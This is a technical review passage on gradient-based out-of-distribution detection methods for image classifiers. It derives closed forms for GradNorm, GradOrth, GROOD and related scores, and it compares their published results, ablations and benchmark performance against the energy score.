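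The next step is to differentiate the divergence with respect to the last layer's weights. Its derivative with respect to logit $k$ is $(p_k - 1/K)/T$. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the derivative with respect to the weight that connects feature $i$ to class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial W_{ki}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)\phi_i.$$

GradNorm is the L1 norm of this gradient, meaning the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. Every entry is a product of a class term and a feature term, so the sum splits into two factors:

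$$\text{GradNorm}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_1\,\sum_k\left|\frac{1}{K}-p_k(x)\right|.$$

A higher GradNorm value means a more familiar input, the opposite of energy. Both factors are available after an ordinary forward pass, so GradNorm needs no backpropagation and almost no extra computation. It also needs no label, no OOD data and, at $T=1$, no tuning.

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives two inputs the same probabilities, 0.91 for the top class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. For both inputs, the absolute differences from the uniform probability of 0.1 sum to 0.81 + 9 × 0.09, or 1.62. If the L1 norms of their features are 40 and 20, their GradNorm scores are 64.8 and 32.4, a difference due entirely to the feature norms. MSP and the divergence from the uniform distribution are the same for both inputs, and energy differs only if their average logits do.

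The feature norm can also outweigh confidence. A third input might have a top probability of 0.55, a probability of 0.05 for every other class, and a feature norm of 40. Its sum over classes is only 0.90, but its GradNorm is 36, so it looks more familiar than the input with a confidence of 0.91 and a feature norm of 20.

The sum over classes is almost constant for confident predictions. With ten classes, it is 1.78 at a confidence of 0.99 and cannot exceed 1.8. GradNorm therefore ranks these inputs mainly by feature norm. Energy has no such limit and keeps falling as the largest logit grows.

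Huang and colleagues report these averages over four OOD datasets:

| Training data and network | FPR95, energy | FPR95, GradNorm | AUROC, energy | AUROC, GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNetv2-101 | 71.03% | 54.70% | 0.827 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 51.29% | 41.00% | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 39.70% | 28.39% | 0.926 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 70.57% | 56.10% | 0.780 | 0.817 |

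"On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild" reports its largest gain in the abstract, a 16.33-point reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet. That gain depends on design choices, including using the last layer instead of earlier layers and the L1 norm instead of other norms, that were compared on the same OOD datasets used to measure the gain.

The 14.47-point gain on CIFAR-100 varies widely across test sets. FPR95 fell by 31 points on Textures, by 21 on crops of LSUN scenes and by 12 on house numbers. On Places365, another collection of scene photographs, it rose from 82.55% to 88.74%. GradNorm also raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on Places365, from 46.48% to 57.85%.

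GradNorm did worse on bigger networks. Across five ImageNet networks of the same family, its FPR95 ranged from 55.84% on one of the two smallest to 66.20% on one of the largest.

Later measurements of GradNorm are much less favourable. In *GROOD*, ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023) report that on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.58 for far-OOD inputs, while the energy score had 0.91. For a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.42, so more often than not it ranked an OOD image as more familiar than an ID image.

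### GradOrth: keeping the part of the gradient that ID data explains

GradNorm counts every feature the same, whatever the feature vector's direction. Behpour and colleagues argue that only some directions matter for ID data and the rest add noise. Their method, GradOrth, finds the important directions and then measures how much of an input's gradient lies along them.

To prepare, GradOrth takes a small sample of ID images, ten per class for ImageNet and five per class for CIFAR. It collects their features in a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the features' squared length. It keeps just enough directions to account for 97% of that squared length, and these span the ID subspace.

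For each test input, GradOrth computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the last layer's weights, projects it onto the ID subspace and takes the L2 norm of the result. A small value marks the input as OOD.

As with GradNorm, the result has a simple closed form. The gradient for one input is a vector of errors $\delta$, with one entry per class, multiplied by the features. If $P$ is the projection onto the ID subspace, the score is

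$$\text{GradOrth}(x) = \lVert\delta(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert P\phi(x)\rVert_2.$$

GradOrth therefore replaces GradNorm's full feature norm with the length of the feature vector's projection onto the ID subspace. If two inputs have equal errors and feature vectors of length 20, but the first vector lies entirely in the subspace and the second has a projection of length 10, the second input gets half the score of the first.

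Behpour and colleagues don't specify which label the loss uses for a test input, although the choice can reverse the score. Take a ten-class classifier that gives one input a top probability of 0.991 and another a top probability of 0.55, with the remainder spread evenly over the other classes:

| Target in the loss | Error size, confident input | Error size, unsure input |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.009 | 0.474 |
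| Uniform distribution | 0.939 | 0.474 |

If the loss uses the predicted class as its target, a confident input gets a tiny error and would usually look OOD under GradOrth's rule. Huang and colleagues observed this reversal in real data, where ID images had smaller gradients than OOD images when the target was the predicted class. GradOrth's rule makes more sense with a uniform target, but anyone reimplementing the method from its description has to guess which target to use. The GradOrth paper also describes GradNorm as a gradient with respect to the network's input, when it is taken with respect to the weights.

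The reported gains over energy are large. On ImageNet, average FPR95 fell from energy's 58.41% to 18.57% with a ResNet-50, and from 62.39% to 27.65% with MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. With a DenseNet-101, it fell from 26.55% to 12.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 33.35% on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Behpour and colleagues ran only the gradient-based methods and copied the other results, including energy's, from an earlier paper.

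Much of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the important directions. Skipping the singular value decomposition and projecting onto the whole space spanned by the sampled features gave an FPR95 of 32.69% on ImageNet with the ResNet-50. The sample has 10,000 images and the features have 2,048 entries, so the sampled features probably span nearly the whole feature space and the projection changes little. If so, about 26 of the 40 points gained over energy come from an ordinary gradient norm, and the other 14 come from the restriction to a subspace.

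GradOrth takes little compute because the decomposition happens once, and each test input then needs a forward pass and a few multiplications. Increasing the number of ID images from 5 to 40 per class on CIFAR-100 lowered FPR95 only slightly, from 33.35% to 32.92%.

### GROOD: a gradient towards an artificial OOD point

GROOD, by ElAraby and colleagues, represents each class by a prototype, the average feature vector of its training images, and adds one artificial prototype for OOD inputs. It differentiates with respect to this artificial prototype, which isn't part of the classifier.

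GROOD creates the OOD prototype from ID images. It averages an image's activations after the first block of the network with the typical activations of the class that the classifier ranks as second most likely, then passes the mixture through the remaining layers. The result should lie near a boundary between classes. GROOD removes mixtures that end up too close to a class prototype and averages the rest to get the OOD prototype.

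It then scores a test input as follows:

1. Measure the distance from the input's features $\phi$ to each class prototype and to the OOD prototype $q$.
2. Use minus these distances as logits and apply softmax, which gives a probability $p_{\text{ood}}$ for the OOD prototype.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the position of $q$, as if the input belonged to a known class.
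4. Find the most similar gradient among those of the training images. The distance to it is the score, and a larger distance means a more unfamiliar input.

The gradient in the third step has a closed form:

$$g(x) = p_{\text{ood}}(x)\,\frac{\phi(x)-q}{\lVert\phi(x)-q\rVert_2}.$$

The gradient's length is $p_{\text{ood}}$, and its direction runs from the OOD prototype to the input's features. (This version is derived in the paper's appendix. The main text's formula uses the OOD label for the input, which would give a length of $1-p_{\text{ood}}$ instead.) If every training image has a $p_{\text{ood}}$ of at most 0.01 and a test input has 0.30, the test input's gradient is at least 0.29 from every training gradient, whatever its direction.

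Here too, the gradient is a convenient way to combine quantities from the forward pass, in this case distances between features. The combination does better than the distance to the OOD prototype alone. For near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-10, that distance had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.894 for the L1 norm of the gradient and 0.912 for the full method.

ElAraby and colleagues report AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

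| Training data and network | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, GROOD | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.809 | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.844 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 0.825 | 0.834 | 0.909 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.948 |

GROOD beats the energy score by one to five points in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, although improving near-OOD detection is one of the method's stated aims.

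The results depend heavily on the artificial prototype. For near-OOD images on ImageNet, AUROC was 0.713 when the prototype was the mean of the class prototypes and 0.835 when it came from artificially corrupted photographs. AUROC rose to 0.910 when the prototype came from 100 images in the OOD test set itself. Such images are not available in advance, but the experiment shows how much of the difficulty lies in choosing the prototype.

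GROOD's main demands are memory to store the training gradients and time to find the most similar one. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so at 2,048 numbers per image, the stored gradients would take up roughly 10 gigabytes before compression. GROOD scored all the CIFAR-10 test sets in 130 seconds, compared with 434 seconds for a method that searches for the nearest training features. GROOD was faster because it used an approximate search index, which the other method could also use.

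### Gradient Short-Circuit: removing the features that raise the top logit

Gu and colleagues return to the energy score but change the features before computing it. They suspect that an OOD input often gets a high logit because a few features happen to match one class. If so, removing those features should reduce the logit sharply, whereas an ID input's logit should have support from many features and fall less.

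Gradient Short-Circuit runs the classifier once and computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features. It sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero. It then estimates the new logits by multiplying the change in each feature by the matching gradient and adding the results to the old logits. It computes the energy from these estimated logits.

A made-up classifier with three features and two classes shows the effect. Its weights are (3, 1, 0) for the first class and (0, 1, 1) for the second. It assigns both inputs below to the first class, where the first feature has the largest gradient.

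| Features | Logits | Energy | Logits without the first feature | New energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2 | 13, 3 | −13.0 | 1, 3 | −3.1 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 12, 7 | −12.0 | 6, 7 | −7.3 |

The first input initially looked slightly more familiar than the second, but its apparent familiarity depended almost entirely on one feature. After the removal, it looks clearly less familiar.

For most of their networks, Gu and colleagues apply the method to the penultimate layer. If the features $\phi$ from that layer are the ones that enter the last layer, the logits are $W\phi + b$, and the gradient of the logit for class $c$ with respect to $\phi$ is row $c$ of $W$. This gradient is the same for every input that the classifier assigns to class $c$, so the method then removes a fixed set of features for each class, which one could list in advance from the weights.

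This makes their explanation harder to accept. They motivate the method by observing that gradients around OOD inputs point in disorganised directions, while those around ID inputs are consistent. But with a linear last layer, two inputs with the same predicted class have identical gradients. Any benefit would have to come from how strongly each input relies on the removed features, as in the example.

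It also affects running time. Gu and colleagues measured the method's running time at 1.98 times that of MSP, or 3.78 times if it runs a second forward pass instead of estimating the new logits. Energy took 1.05 times as long as MSP. But for a linear layer, the estimate is exact and the gradients are already stored as weights, so a simpler implementation would need neither a backward pass nor a second forward pass.

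The reported improvements over the energy score on CIFAR are even larger than GradOrth's. With a DenseNet-101, average FPR95 fell from 26.55% to 7.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 23.15% on CIFAR-100.

There are two reasons to treat these figures with caution. Gu and colleagues describe every result as an average over five runs, but the CIFAR averages for energy and six other methods match those in the GradOrth paper to two decimal places. New runs would be unlikely to reproduce all of them, so the older methods' results probably come from earlier papers and different trained networks. Also, a separate experiment with the same settings on CIFAR-100 gives Gradient Short-Circuit an FPR95 of 25.75% instead of 23.15%.

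The ImageNet results have further problems. The energy scores listed for ResNet-50 are identical to those for MobileNetV2 on all four OOD datasets, so they can't show a gain on ResNet-50. For MobileNetV2, the listed figures imply that average FPR95 falls from 62.39% to 25.20%, but they give Gradient Short-Circuit the same value, 22.65%, on two quite different datasets, one of plants and animals and one of scenes.

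### GReg: smoothing the energy during training

GReg applies gradients to energy fine-tuning. In *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning sets the energy at each training image but does not control the energy of similar images. Two outliers can have the same high energy, with the energy staying high around one and dropping sharply around the other. A small change to the second image may be enough to make the detector accept it.

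GReg therefore adds a penalty on the norm of the energy's input gradient:

$$L_{\nabla} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{E(x)\le m_{\text{in}}\}\,\lVert\nabla_x E(x)\rVert\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{E(x)\ge m_{\text{out}}\}\,\lVert\nabla_x E(x)\rVert\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the CIFAR experiments, the full training loss is

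$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{energy}} + L_{\nabla}.$$

The two penalties apply to different images. With the CIFAR-10 margins from the previous section, −23 and −5, an ID image with an energy of −11 incurs only the energy penalty, which pushes its energy down. An ID image at −25 is already low enough, so it incurs only the gradient penalty, which flattens the energy around it. GReg leaves misplaced images out of the gradient penalty because flattening the energy around them would give their neighbours the wrong energy too.

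Sharifi and colleagues support the method with a Lipschitz argument. Suppose that within a distance $r$ of an image $x$, the energy changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of distance. If the detector accepts inputs with energies up to a threshold $\gamma$ and $x$ is below it, then the detector also accepts every input within a distance of

$$\min\left(r,\ \frac{\gamma - E(x)}{L_x}\right).$$

For a threshold of −10 and an image with an energy of −14, the guaranteed distance is 2 if $L_x = 2$ and 4 if $L_x = 1$, provided $r$ is at least that large. The same reasoning applies to OOD inputs above the threshold.

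The guarantee requires a known bound $L_x$ for the whole neighbourhood, but GReg only reduces the gradient at the training images. Sharifi and colleagues note that many networks are exactly linear in a small region around almost any input, so the gradient at one point describes the logits throughout that region. But nobody knows how large the region is, and the energy is not a linear function of the logits. The guarantee also covers only whether neighbouring inputs get the same decision, not whether that decision is right, and it does not apply to an OOD image far from all the training images.

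GReg+ adds a way to choose auxiliary images. In each training step, it groups a large batch of them by feature similarity, with as many groups as there are ID images in the step. It then takes the lowest-energy and highest-energy images from each group. The low-energy image scores as familiar, which the energy penalty can correct, and the high-energy image is suitable for the gradient penalty. The grouping prevents the method from choosing many similar images.

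The fairest comparison is with energy fine-tuning, since it also uses auxiliary outliers. On CIFAR-10, GReg lowered average FPR95 from 11.26% to 7.93% with a DenseNet-101 and gave similar gains on two other networks. The results on harder data were mixed:

| FPR95 | Energy score | Energy fine-tuning | GReg | GReg+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68.46% | 62.77% | 59.60% | 50.78% |
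| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 78.91% | 64.37% | 56.29% | 30.55% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, DenseNet-121 | 56.55% | 45.23% | 47.26% | 35.08% |

In the ImageNet experiment, the other 990 classes served as auxiliary outliers. GReg's FPR95 was two points worse than that of energy fine-tuning, although its AUROC improved from 0.886 to 0.901. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.829.

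The gradient penalty explains little of GReg+'s success. When Sharifi and colleagues kept GReg+'s method of choosing outlier images but removed the gradient penalty, FPR95 was 31.77% on CIFAR-100 with the DenseNet-101, only 1.2 points worse than with the full method. So nearly all of the 34-point gain over energy fine-tuning came from choosing better outliers, and perhaps from longer training, since they trained the GReg+ networks for CIFAR from scratch.

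At test time, GReg and GReg+ need no more computation than the ordinary energy score. Training takes more because each step has to differentiate a gradient. The networks also became less accurate. A WideResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10 classified 94.84% of test images correctly, compared with 88.15% after energy fine-tuning, 89.55% with GReg and 83.06% with GReg+.

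## Ablation experiments on what gradients add

GradNorm's gradient reduces to the size of the features and how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, both of which are available after an ordinary forward pass. GradNorm's gains over the energy score may therefore not depend on differentiation at all. Ablation experiments, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, can test this.

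### GradNorm's own ablations

Huang and colleagues ran theirs on an ImageNet classifier for which the energy score had an average FPR95 of 71.03% and an AUROC of 0.827. They began with the choice of weights:

| Weights used for the gradient | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First block of layers | 73.52% | 0.764 |
| Second block | 74.34% | 0.766 |
| Third block | 71.73% | 0.781 |
| Fourth block | 65.07% | 0.851 |
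| All weights | 69.35% | 0.811 |
| Last layer only | 54.70% | 0.863 |

Taking the gradient over all the network's weights gave a slightly better FPR95 than energy but a worse AUROC. The large gain appeared only when the gradient was taken over the last layer's weights, where it contains only information from the features and the probabilities.

The choice of norm mattered even more. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm raised FPR95 from 54.70% to 76.83%, nearly six points worse than energy. Both norms summarise the same gradient, so using the gradient doesn't fully explain the gain. L1 wasn't the best choice on every dataset. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.8 reduced FPR95 on Textures from 61.42% to 33.40%, but raised it from 50.03% to 66.25% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs.

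Huang and colleagues also tested the two factors separately. The feature norm alone had an FPR95 of 71.00% and an AUROC of 0.747, and the output factor alone had 73.18% and 0.817. Their product, GradNorm, had 54.70% and 0.863. Neither factor alone was much better than energy, so the gain on ImageNet came from combining them.

The temperature experiment is a good check on this account. At a very low temperature, softmax gives almost all the probability to one class for nearly every input, so the output factor is almost constant and only the feature norm should matter. At $T=0.0625$, GradNorm's FPR95 was 70.95% and its AUROC was 0.747, nearly identical to the results for the feature norm alone.

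GradNorm clearly beat the Kullback–Leibler divergence that it differentiates, and Huang and colleagues took this as evidence for the "superiority of gradient space". But differentiating the divergence also multiplies the result by the feature norm. A fairer control would multiply an output score by the feature norm without taking a gradient.

### Scores with and without gradients

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) included that control in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, along with a broader comparison of gradient scores. They took pretrained classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (the house numbers used earlier) and CIFAR-10, and tested each one on images from the other two datasets, giving six pairings of ID and OOD data with 10,000 images from each dataset.

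Their seven gradient scores differ in which labels they use, which norm they take, and whether they average the gradients before or after measuring their size. One is a new score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient's size over labels drawn from the classifier's own predicted probabilities. For the last layer at $T=1$, it reduces to

$$\text{ExGrad}(x) = 2\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_1\sum_k p_k(x)\,\big(1-p_k(x)\big).$$

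The sum is near zero for a confident prediction, so a higher ExGrad value means a more unfamiliar input. Igoe and colleagues also tested the output factors of GradNorm and ExGrad without the feature norm. The table shows the mean AUROC over the six pairings and the standard deviation between pairings:

| Score | Gradient of last layer | Gradient of whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm of the average gradient, predicted probabilities | 0.741 ± 0.081 | 0.725 ± 0.086 |
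| Average L1 norm, uniform labels | 0.850 ± 0.135 | 0.825 ± 0.120 |
| Average squared L2 norm, uniform labels | 0.887 ± 0.107 | 0.867 ± 0.148 |
| GradNorm | 0.906 ± 0.092 | 0.892 ± 0.087 |
| Squared L2 norms weighted by log-probability | 0.910 ± 0.090 | 0.921 ± 0.106 |
| Average squared L2 norm, predicted probabilities | 0.919 ± 0.041 | 0.921 ± 0.034 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 ± 0.047 | 0.926 ± 0.053 |
| ExGrad's output factor, no gradient | 0.933 ± 0.063 | |
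| GradNorm's output factor, no gradient | 0.935 ± 0.064 | |

The two gradient-free scores performed best, but they lead ExGrad by less than one point, and the spreads are much larger than that. The six pairings also use only three classifiers. These results show that gradients weren't needed for good detection here, but they aren't enough to rank the top few scores.

Two of the gradient scores are odder than they look. The score in the first row should be exactly zero for every input, because

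$$\sum_k p_k\,\nabla\log p_k = \nabla\sum_k p_k = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Its AUROC of about 0.73 must come from rounding errors, or from code that differs from the formula.

The last-layer version of the second row is the feature norm in disguise. For label $k$, the L1 norm of the gradient is $2(1-p_k)\lVert\phi\rVert_1$. Averaging over all labels with equal weight gives $\tfrac{2(K-1)}{K}\lVert\phi\rVert_1$, and the probabilities drop out. Igoe and colleagues' results for the individual pairings therefore show what each of GradNorm's factors does. The last row gives Huang and colleagues' ImageNet results for comparison. All figures are AUROC:

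| ID data, OOD data | Feature norm | Output factor | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVHN | 0.939 | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.974 | 0.896 |
| SVHN, MNIST | 0.606 | 0.811 | 0.735 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.817 | 0.955 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10, MNIST | 0.886 | 0.928 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.995 | 0.948 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet, average of four sets | 0.747 | 0.817 | 0.863 |

Multiplying the output factor by the feature norm worsened detection in five of the six small pairings, but improved it on all four OOD sets for ImageNet.

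Plain MSP averaged 0.932 on the six pairings, practically the same as the best score, GradNorm's output factor. The two are close because, when only the top class has a probability above $1/K$, the output factor equals $2(p_{\max}-1/K)$ and ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. This condition holds for most confident predictions over ten classes.

### Results on ImageNet

Igoe and colleagues then used the same ImageNet classifier and the same four OOD sets as Huang and colleagues. Here the output scores did worse than GradNorm when used alone, but the negative energy multiplied by the feature norm did better:

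| Output score | AUROC alone | AUROC times feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Negative energy | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| GradNorm's output factor | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |
| One minus ExGrad's output factor | 0.799 | 0.748 |

The product of energy and feature norm, which uses no derivatives, beat GradNorm on all four sets. Igoe and colleagues raised the product's average AUROC to 0.917 by replacing the L1 norm of the features with one that has an exponent of 0.3. They found that setting by trying 48 combinations on the test data, and they acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison.

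ExGrad itself fell to 0.694 on ImageNet, and Igoe and colleagues were unsure why. A possible reason is that the two factors in its formula offset each other, since ID images tend to have large feature norms but small values of $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$.

That can't explain the 0.748 in the table's last row, where Igoe and colleagues reversed the output factor so that both factors should point the same way. This score is almost exactly what Huang and colleagues found for the feature norm alone, and the results on each of the four OOD sets agree to within half a point. The output factor may have been nearly constant, for example if the code averaged it over the thousand classes instead of summing it.

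### The feature-extraction hypothesis

In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) argued that gradients should help because they measure how much a network would have to change to represent an input properly. An unfamiliar input should produce larger gradients because the network would also need new features, whereas it already has suitable features for a familiar one. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis.

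GradNorm rests on the opposite prediction, that the gradient towards a uniform target is larger for ID inputs.

Both predictions can be right because they concern different losses. Lee and AlRegib's experiments used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and a "confounding label" that marks every class as correct. Igoe and colleagues instead describe both methods as using a uniform target. Lee and AlRegib also measured gradients throughout the network. In a classifier trained on MNIST, they found gradients were smaller for MNIST images than for four sets of colour photographs.

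Their detector doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. It records the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights and feeds these norms to a small network, which learns to separate ID from OOD images. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) uses the same kind of input. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Lee and AlRegib report an AUROC of 0.998 on SVHN, compared with 0.971 for the Mahalanobis score. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, their detector reaches 0.932 and the Mahalanobis score 0.997.

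The small network had a big advantage because it had seen other images from the same OOD dataset during training. When Huang and colleagues trained it on random noise instead and tested it on ImageNet, its average AUROC was 0.783, well below GradNorm's 0.863, though its FPR95 on Textures was still lower than GradNorm's (43.39% against 61.42%).

Igoe and colleagues object to the hypothesis because a network could make its prediction uniform at a single input without new features, by adjusting the last layer with no regard for other inputs. They therefore designed a score, BatchGrad, whose loss also includes one correctly labelled training image from each class. To do well on this loss, a network has to tell the test image apart from the training images. If gradients reveal a need for new features, the whole network's gradient should now work better than the last layer's.

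The result was the reverse, with a mean AUROC of 0.787 for the whole network and 0.925 for the last layer. But the whole gap comes from one classifier:

| ID data, OOD data | BatchGrad, whole network | BatchGrad, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, MNIST | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.922 |
| MNIST, SVHN | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.505 | 0.920 |
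| CIFAR-10, MNIST | 0.502 | 0.921 |

Over the first four pairings, the two versions both average about 0.93. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, the whole-network version was no better than guessing, although other whole-network scores worked well on that classifier. Perhaps the gradients of the ten training images, which are the same for every test image, were so large that they hid the part that varies. If so, the failure would come from a flaw in the score and would be little evidence for or against the hypothesis.

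Huang and colleagues' comparison of layers is better evidence against the idea that gradients from earlier layers help, since using all the weights did worse than using the last layer alone. But these experiments add all the layers' gradients into one number. Lee and AlRegib keep the layers separate, and a detector that weighs them differently could use patterns that are lost in a total. Igoe and colleagues also allow that gradients may contain useful information that existing methods don't exploit.

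### Methods that reduce differently

Igoe and colleagues' argument covers scores that reduce to a feature term times an output term. GradOrth is one such score. GROOD, Gradient Short-Circuit and GReg need separate treatment.

GROOD's gradient also has a closed form, but it is built from distances between features. ElAraby and colleagues argue that gradients contain more information than distances, citing GROOD's AUROC of 0.938 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.843 for the distance to its artificial OOD prototype. The comparison favors GROOD because its gradient includes $p_{\text{ood}}$, which depends on the distances to all the class prototypes as well as to the OOD prototype, and its final score also uses a search for the nearest training example.

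A better control is a nearest-neighbour score on the ordinary features, which ElAraby and colleagues include in their main results:

| AUROC | Near-OOD, features | Near-OOD, GROOD | Far-OOD, features | Far-OOD, GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.789 | 0.824 | 0.844 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 0.789 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.906 | 0.908 |

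Transforming the features into gradients added less than a point on CIFAR-10 but much more on ImageNet with the ResNet-50. So the transformation can be useful, even though computing it requires no differentiation.

Gradient Short-Circuit uses gradients to choose which features to remove, and this choice affects how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. For a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, Gu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 25.75% after removing the 5% of features with the largest gradients, 45.32% after removing a random 5%, and 62.18% after removing the 5% with the smallest gradients. But if the features feed directly into a linear last layer, these gradients are just the predicted class's weights, so the experiment shows only that large weights are a good guide to which features to remove.

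If the logits were a linear function of the modified features, the estimated logits would be exact. But Gu and colleagues found average errors in the energy of 0.06 for ID images and 0.10 for OOD images, so something non-linear may lie between those features and the logits.

They also tried the method at earlier layers, where the gradient does vary between inputs. FPR95 was 35.21% after the second block and 29.42% after the third, compared with 23.15% at the penultimate layer. These results give no sign that input-specific gradients are better. The experiment's baseline of 80.13% is the figure for MSP, so using it overstates the gain over energy. A direct test would remove the features with each class's largest weights, without computing any gradient.

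GReg is the only one of the three methods that clearly needs differentiation. Its penalty uses the energy's gradient with respect to the input image, which depends on every layer and can't be computed from the features and probabilities alone. Sharifi and colleagues show that the penalty slows the growth of this gradient during training, while the energy loss falls about as fast as it does without the penalty. But as the previous section described, the penalty explains little of GReg+'s improvement.

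### What to expect on other tasks

These ablations suggest that a score based on feature norm and output shape should help only where both mean roughly what they do in an ImageNet classifier. This is an inference, but it leads to specific predictions.

With two classes, as in many sentiment and medical tasks, GradNorm's output factor is exactly $2(p_{\max}-\tfrac12)$. This factor ranks inputs in the same order as MSP, so GradNorm can improve on MSP only if familiar inputs have larger features.

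Whether gradients help depends on the network. A standard Vision Transformer normalises its features just before the last layer, which removes much of the variation in their size. This may be why GradNorm did worse than guessing on a Vision Transformer in ElAraby and colleagues' tests. Many text models are also transformers, so good results with convolutional image networks are weak evidence that GradNorm will work on text.

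A regression model has no class probabilities. If it has a single output $w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, the gradient of that output with respect to the weights $w$ is $\phi(x)$, so the gradient norm is the feature norm. In a test on materials, the feature norm detected unfamiliar inputs no better than chance.

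## Image benchmarks and audits of how gains are measured

Huang and colleagues found that GradNorm outperformed the energy score in all four of their settings, but it did far worse than the energy score in later measurements. Such disagreements are hard to settle from published numbers because papers on OOD detection use different classifiers, test images and tuning rules. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, runs every post-hoc score on the same trained classifiers and test images.

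### GradNorm and energy on the same classifiers

The table gives AUROC. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 figures are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18. The ImageNet figures come from one pretrained ResNet-50.

| Training data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, GradNorm | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.549 | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.576 |
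| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.701 | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.728 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.843 |
| ImageNet | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.730 | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.903 |

The original ranking does not hold. GradNorm beats energy in one of the eight comparisons, far-OOD detection on ImageNet, and by less than a point. On CIFAR-10 it is about 33 points behind, a gap many times larger than the variation between training runs. (The energy figures that ElAraby and colleagues report are identical to these, and so is their GradNorm figure for far-OOD images on CIFAR-10. They probably took them from the benchmark, so their results don't confirm these independently.)

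GradNorm wins only in the setting closest to Huang and colleagues' main experiment, since most of the datasets that earlier papers used would count as far-OOD here. The CIFAR results in that paper are harder to reconcile with the table. Huang and colleagues used a smaller network (ResNet-20) and partly different test sets, and nobody has isolated which difference matters.

GradNorm's closed form helps explain its poor result on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, its output factor ranks most confident predictions just as MSP does, and MSP reaches 0.907 on far-OOD images. GradNorm reaches only 0.576, so the feature norm must be counteracting the output factor. The OOD images must therefore tend to have larger feature norms than the CIFAR-10 images, contrary to the assumption behind GradNorm.

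Energy's own advantage over MSP is also smaller than the 2020 results suggested. Energy outperforms MSP by between half a point and four points on far-OOD images, but is slightly worse on near-OOD images in three of the four rows.

ODIN, the other gradient-based score in the benchmark, beats energy only on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200 (0.917 against 0.909), even though Zhang and colleagues tuned its settings on validation data. The comparison does not include GradOrth, GROOD, Gradient Short-Circuit or GReg, so they still lack a test of this kind.

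Gains from other modifications of energy are also inconsistent. ASH deletes most of a network's late activations and computes the energy from what remains. On far-OOD images, it raises AUROC from energy's 0.895 to 0.957 for ImageNet but lowers it from 0.912 to 0.785 for CIFAR-10. ASH also performs much worse when the ImageNet classifier is a transformer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method consistently performs best and suspect that developers have tailored most post-hoc scores to convolutional networks.

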